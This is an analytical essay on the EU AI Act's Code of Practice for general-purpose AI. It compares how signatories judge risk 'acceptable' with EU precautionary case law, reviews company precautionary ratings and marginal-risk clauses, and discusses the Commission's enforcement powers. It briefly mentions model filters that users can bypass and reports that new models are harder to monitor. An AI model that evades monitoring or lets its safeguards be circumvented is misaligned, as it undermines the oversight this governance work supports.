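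Commitment 8 affects who inside the company decides. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory is presumed to comply if the executives who run research or products also own the risk, while a different executive with no responsibility for those areas monitors the risk and conducts the assessments. A board committee oversees both roles, and an audit function checks the system. The European Commission's October report on Commitment 8 concentrates on this Measure because it is the part that most needs clarification.

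The arrangement resembles the one in *Pfizer*, where a scientific committee assessed the risk and the Council decided how much of it to accept. Unlike the Council, which had no product to sell, a head of product who owns the risk also wants the product released, and Measure 8.1 does not give the risk executive a veto.

Outsiders have little formal influence on the decision. A Framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" external actors, including governments, influence the decision, so a signatory can comply by stating that they do not. The Model Report is due when the model goes on the market, so the AI Office has no period to read it and object before then.

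### Where an authority decides first

In *Blaise* (C-616/17, 2019), the Court of Justice considered whether a company may supply the evidence on its own product. French activists had damaged containers of glyphosate weedkiller. At their criminal trial, they argued that the EU's pesticides regulation breached the precautionary principle, partly because manufacturers provide the studies that authorities rely on. The French court asked the Court of Justice whether the regulation was valid.

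The Court upheld the rule that the applicant must prove that a pesticide meets the conditions for approval, because the rule helps to ensure that nobody presumes the pesticide to be harmless. But the Court also said that the authority must consider the most reliable and recent research from elsewhere, and may not automatically give the applicant's studies the most weight. The authority must refuse approval if the applicant has not proved its case. The data must also be sufficient to exclude, on current knowledge, the risk that the product causes cancer or is toxic in the long term.

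*Blaise* helps defenders of the Code answer the complaint that companies should not test their own models. It gives less support for letting companies make the final decision, because the Court accepted company evidence in a system where someone else checks it and can refuse approval.

*Waddenzee* (C-127/02, 2004) set a stricter test. The Wadden Sea is a protected tidal area on the Dutch coast where many birds feed on shellfish. The Dutch government issued yearly licences to dredge it for cockles, and two conservation groups objected. Under Article 6(3) of the Habitats Directive, an authority may approve a project only after making sure it will not harm the integrity of the protected site. The Court held that the authority can be sure only where "no reasonable scientific doubt remains" about the absence of harm, and must otherwise refuse approval.

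As an exception, Article 6(4) lets a government approve a harmful project for imperative reasons of overriding public interest, but only if no alternative exists and the government compensates for the damage. Authorities consider the public benefit separately, after the finding on harm, so they can't use it to downplay scientific doubt.

The regimes compare as follows:

| Regime | Who decides | What must be shown | If doubt remains |
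|---|---|---|---|
| Habitats Directive | Public authority, before the project | No reasonable scientific doubt that the site is safe | Refusal, with a narrow public-interest exception |
| Pesticide approval | Public authority, before sale | The applicant's proof that the product meets the criteria | Refusal |
| Restricting an approved pesticide | The Commission, after approval | Solid and convincing evidence raising reasonable doubt about safety | The manufacturer must prove safety again |
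| The Code | The signatory | A justified finding that the risk meets its own criteria, with a margin | No release until the signatory resolves the doubt |

On paper, the last row is almost as strict as the first two. In practice, the signatory also judges whether any doubt remains.

### The standard of proof in "acceptable"

The Code's Glossary does not define "acceptable", and no Measure attaches a level of confidence to the word.

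Suppose that after all the tests, a signatory's experts estimate a 20% chance that a model exceeds the company's cyber offence tier. The courts have not turned their legal standards into numbers, but if evidence supported a 20% chance that a project would harm a protected site, it would be hard to say that no reasonable scientific doubt remained. A pesticide applicant whose data left a 20% chance of long-term toxicity would not have ruled it out either.

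Under the Code, what happens when doubt remains depends on the rule the signatory wrote in its Framework. If the rule requires the company to rule out that the model has reached the tier, and it cannot, it must add the safeguards for that tier or hold the model back. If the rule requires only that the best estimate, plus ten points, be below the tier, the same model may well pass. A company using either rule could claim to have followed Measure 4.2. The signatory must justify its release, but it also chooses the standard of proof.

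Applying the *Waddenzee* test to whole models would amount to a ban, because no company could remove all reasonable doubt about how people will use a model. A bird sanctuary has boundaries and a known list of species, but a general-purpose model has millions of users, who put it to uses nobody has thought of. Misuse also depends on what other people choose to do, which is harder to predict than how dredging will affect a mudflat.

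The test would work better on narrower questions. A signatory could reasonably have to show that no serious doubt remains that its filters withstand a specified kind of attack for a specified time. It could then use a looser standard to estimate the likely number of attackers.

A shared standard would also let the AI Office compare companies. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. One signatory may therefore accept a level of risk that another would reject, without anyone noticing.

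### Companies that acted on doubt

Anthropic and OpenAI have several times treated a model as dangerous without proof that it was:

| Date | Model and precaution | What the company said it knew | Status of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 safeguards | It could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold for chemical and biological weapons | Not yet published |
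| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, "High" for biology | It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm | Published a week earlier, before the Act's duties applied |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, "High" for cybersecurity | It had no definitive evidence, but could not rule out that the model reached the threshold | Applicable, but the Commission could not yet enforce the Act |
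| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, possibly "Critical" for cybersecurity | It could not rule out the highest rating | The Commission's enforcement powers were five days old |

Anthropic cited the most specific evidence. In a trial before the release of Claude Opus 4, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Planning is an early step, and a good plan does not show that its author could carry it out. Anthropic therefore did not claim that the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3, its name for a set of stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. It said that it could no longer rule this out, as it had done for all its earlier models.

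OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex were mainly about the absence of proof. For Astra, Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI had also paused internal work that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for "Critical" models, so the doubt had consequences before any release. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra "Critical", having previously said that it could not rule the rating out. Two days later it began releasing the model, with limits on its cyber capabilities.

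In each case, the company acted because it could not rule out a danger, which is close to the trigger in *Waddenzee*. The consequence was much milder, though. A Dutch authority in doubt had to refuse the licence, whereas all four models reached customers with extra safeguards. This may have been the right response, since a company can loosen safeguards once better evidence arrives and gains useful data from a controlled release. Companies can also afford this precaution, because they can still sell the model.

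The Code probably played little part in these decisions. Anthropic's decision came first, and all four ratings use the companies' own categories. The Code was legally relevant only to the two decisions in 2026. OpenAI's framework for complying with the Code also adapts the company's existing safety practices, according to Infobae's *Desde las marcas de agua hasta la ciberdefensa* (2026).

Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to Claude Mythos, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to reduce the risk of misuse and give defenders time to adapt. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, a legal commentary, interprets this as the kind of staged access that the guidance on systemic risk recommends. The restricted access matches one of the examples in Measure 5.1, but that does not show that the Code was the reason for it.

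Restricted access deserves more scrutiny than it gets. Companies now usually restrict access to a model when they are in doubt about cyber offence, but GovAI found that evaluations of biological risk have largely focused on standard public releases and covered trusted access programmes less consistently. Vetted users often receive versions with fewer filters, so if the vetting fails, an attacker gets a more useful model than the public can.

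These examples are also a selective sample, because companies announce their cautious decisions. Outsiders usually learn that a company released a model despite doubts only if the company discloses it, as with the monitoring of Astra's reasoning.

### Marginal-risk clauses

A company may also argue that its model adds little risk because a rival's model is already just as dangerous. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* distinguishes two ways of measuring the risk a model adds. Comparing the model with a baseline such as people who have no AI is generally sensible. The newer practice is to compare it with competitors' models. Some companies' safety frameworks allow them to weaken their safeguards if a rival has released a model with similar capabilities and weaker safeguards.

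Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risk landscape has changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The argument behind these clauses has some merit. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, a strict filter on the next one may inconvenience honest users and prevent little crime. The Code accepts a version of this argument for security. Commitment 6, on protecting models from theft, does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download, since a thief would gain nothing by stealing it.

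The argument has a serious flaw when applied to safeguards against misuse. Suppose attackers commit ten serious cyberattacks a year with one unsafe model. Five other companies then relax their safeguards one after another, and each adds one attack a year. No company increases the total by more than 10%, but together they raise it by half, from 10 to 15. Even if the first company later repairs its filters, the attackers can still use its rivals' models.

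Under Article 6(3) of the EU's Habitats Directive, authorities assess a project's effects "in combination with other plans or projects", so a developer cannot use existing damage to justify adding a little more. Measure 4.2 is less explicit, but its test is whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, which does not obviously let a provider accept more risk because of what rivals have done. The "similarly safe or safer" rule in Appendix 2 does allow comparisons, but the reference model must count as safe, whereas a marginal-risk clause uses an unsafe one.

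The AI Office discussed these clauses with companies at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce on 17 July 2026. It published its account on 3 August, according to the German outlet Digital Magazin. The Office limits the clauses to exceptional circumstances and requires evidence and procedural safeguards, according to CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* and Maiziere (2026) in *Dispatch from Brussels*, a newsletter of the British technology trade association techUK. Maiziere thinks this limit narrows the clauses considerably.

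Digital Magazin goes further, reporting that a provider would have to document which rival model it uses as a reference and which checks it will still carry out, and that the Office could reject the evidence. The other two accounts do not mention these demands, so they may be the outlet's interpretation. Digital Magazin also notes that the Office has not yet settled how to decide whether a rival's model is less safe.

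The clauses still have effect under the Office's position. In an emergency, for instance if a rival published the weights of a very dangerous model, a company might want to give defenders a less restricted model quickly, and a flat prohibition would get in the way. But "exceptional" will mean little if rivals regularly release unsafe models. A company relying on the exception should at least have to explain why both the combined risk and the share it would add are acceptable.

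### Reviewing the decision

EU precautionary measures are provisional, and authorities must revisit them as the science develops. The Code also requires reviews of the Framework (Measure 1.3) and the Model Report (Measure 7.6). The important difference is that, while people look for better evidence, a precautionary ban stays in force but a model released under the Code stays on the market.

Under both Measures, serious incidents and near misses can be grounds for review, even when they involve only a similar model. An accident with one company's cyber model could therefore oblige several other companies to check theirs.

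According to Maiziere, the AI Office said at the July meeting that data on how people use a model complement pre-release tests but do not replace them. A signatory that sees an unexpected pattern of use could have to redo part of its assessment even if its test scores have not changed.

The Code's weak point is timing. A signatory that deliberately changes its model must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. For other triggers, including an incident, it "should" update the report within a reasonable time. During that time, the model stays available unless the signatory decides that the risk is unacceptable or foresees that it soon will be. The 2009 pesticides regulation sets a harder deadline. It limits a first approval to ten years, and the company must prove its case again to keep selling.

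Measure 1.3 also allows a signatory to change the standard. A Framework assessment must examine adherence, including any failures to adhere and the reasons for them. But a company that keeps missing its own limit could rewrite the limit instead of improving its safeguards, as long as the changelog explains why. EU authorities can also change what level of risk they accept, but they must justify the change publicly, and companies and governments can challenge it in court.

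An authority that takes a precautionary measure must compare the likely benefits and drawbacks of acting and of not acting. The Code places no real equivalent duty on signatories. They don't have to show that a model benefits anyone before releasing it, or estimate what the public would lose if they held it back.

This omission has two opposing effects. Since the AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, a signatory should not be able to call a high risk acceptable because its model is useful. But it could still build benefits into its acceptance criteria, where they would be hard to spot. Following the Habitats Directive's method would be more honest, because the signatory would first establish the harm and then argue openly that the public interest outweighs it. ALLAI's proposal that providers demonstrate a public benefit would fit that method, although a company is a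 poor judge of the public interest.

### The powers in Articles 91 to 93

The AI Act lets the Commission check a provider's decision after the fact. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has received is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. An alert from the Scientific Panel can prompt an evaluation.

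Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider take mitigation measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined under Article 101. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission used the first of these tools within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while a legal summary on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents providers and he describes the documents at first hand. Although the requests were titled "Simple request for information", providers can be fined for ignoring one or giving a misleading answer.

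Sources also disagree about who received which questions. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports instead that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq's account is more detailed and fits better with the small number of companies that build models with systemic risk. Arab 48 adds that the requests alone do not establish a breach.

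According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later went back to OpenAI and Anthropic with more pointed questions. It asked how many safety incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These questions concern the conditions for an update under Measure 7.6. A company that had an incident and left its assessment unchanged would have to explain why its original case for release still held.

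Information requests are limited because the company under investigation writes the answers. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use every step from evaluation to fines and removal from the market. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. She considers such access necessary but not sufficient while providers set their own criteria.

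### What it would take to restrict a model

The Act sets a clear evidential threshold for only one of the measures in Article 93, mitigation, which the Commission may request where its evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. For restriction, withdrawal or recall, the text as adopted in 2024 requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". WSGR Data Advisor and Mondaq both describe restriction as a step for serious cases, which is a sensible reading, although the article contains no such wording.

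A court would be unlikely to accept less evidence for removing a model than for requiring a better filter, so the Commission should expect to need its own evaluation in both cases. "Serious and substantiated concern" is close to the "solid and convincing evidence" that the Court of Justice requires before the Commission restricts an approved pesticide. Under either standard, the Commission must show more than a hypothetical risk but does not have to prove harm.

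Suppose a signatory reports that its model completed a simulated attack on a power company in 4 of 200 attempts. The AI Office repeats the test with better tools and records 30 successes, again in 200 attempts. It also finds that an ordinary user can get past the model's filters in an afternoon. Together, these results would support a serious concern, because they show that the model has the capability and that attackers could use it. If the filters had held, the higher score would mainly be a reason to demand a new assessment.

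The Commission would then have to explain why a milder measure was not enough. If a new filter or a limit on anonymous accounts would solve the problem, withdrawal would probably be disproportionate. If the provider had published the model's weights, withdrawal might be proportionate in principle but useless, since copies would remain in circulation. After the fipronil judgment, the Commission would also be wise to record what European businesses and researchers would lose from a withdrawal if it relied on the precautionary principle. The neonicotinoid case suggests that a short analysis could be enough.

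The Commission can more easily make a case against a provider's risk assessment than against the model itself. A provider that never tested for one of the specified risks, or could not produce its reasons for accepting one, may have breached Article 55 whether or not the model is dangerous, so the Commission can fine it for an intentional or negligent breach without first proving danger. This is the nearest the Act comes to reversing the burden of proof, but it works better as punishment than as prevention, because a fine for inadequate testing or documentation does not take the model off the market.

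The AI Office may also open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. This would often be the most attractive outcome for a company that wants to keep selling and an Office short of evaluators. It would also turn the provider's proposal for handling the doubt into a legal obligation, which the provider could no longer loosen by recording the change in a changelog.
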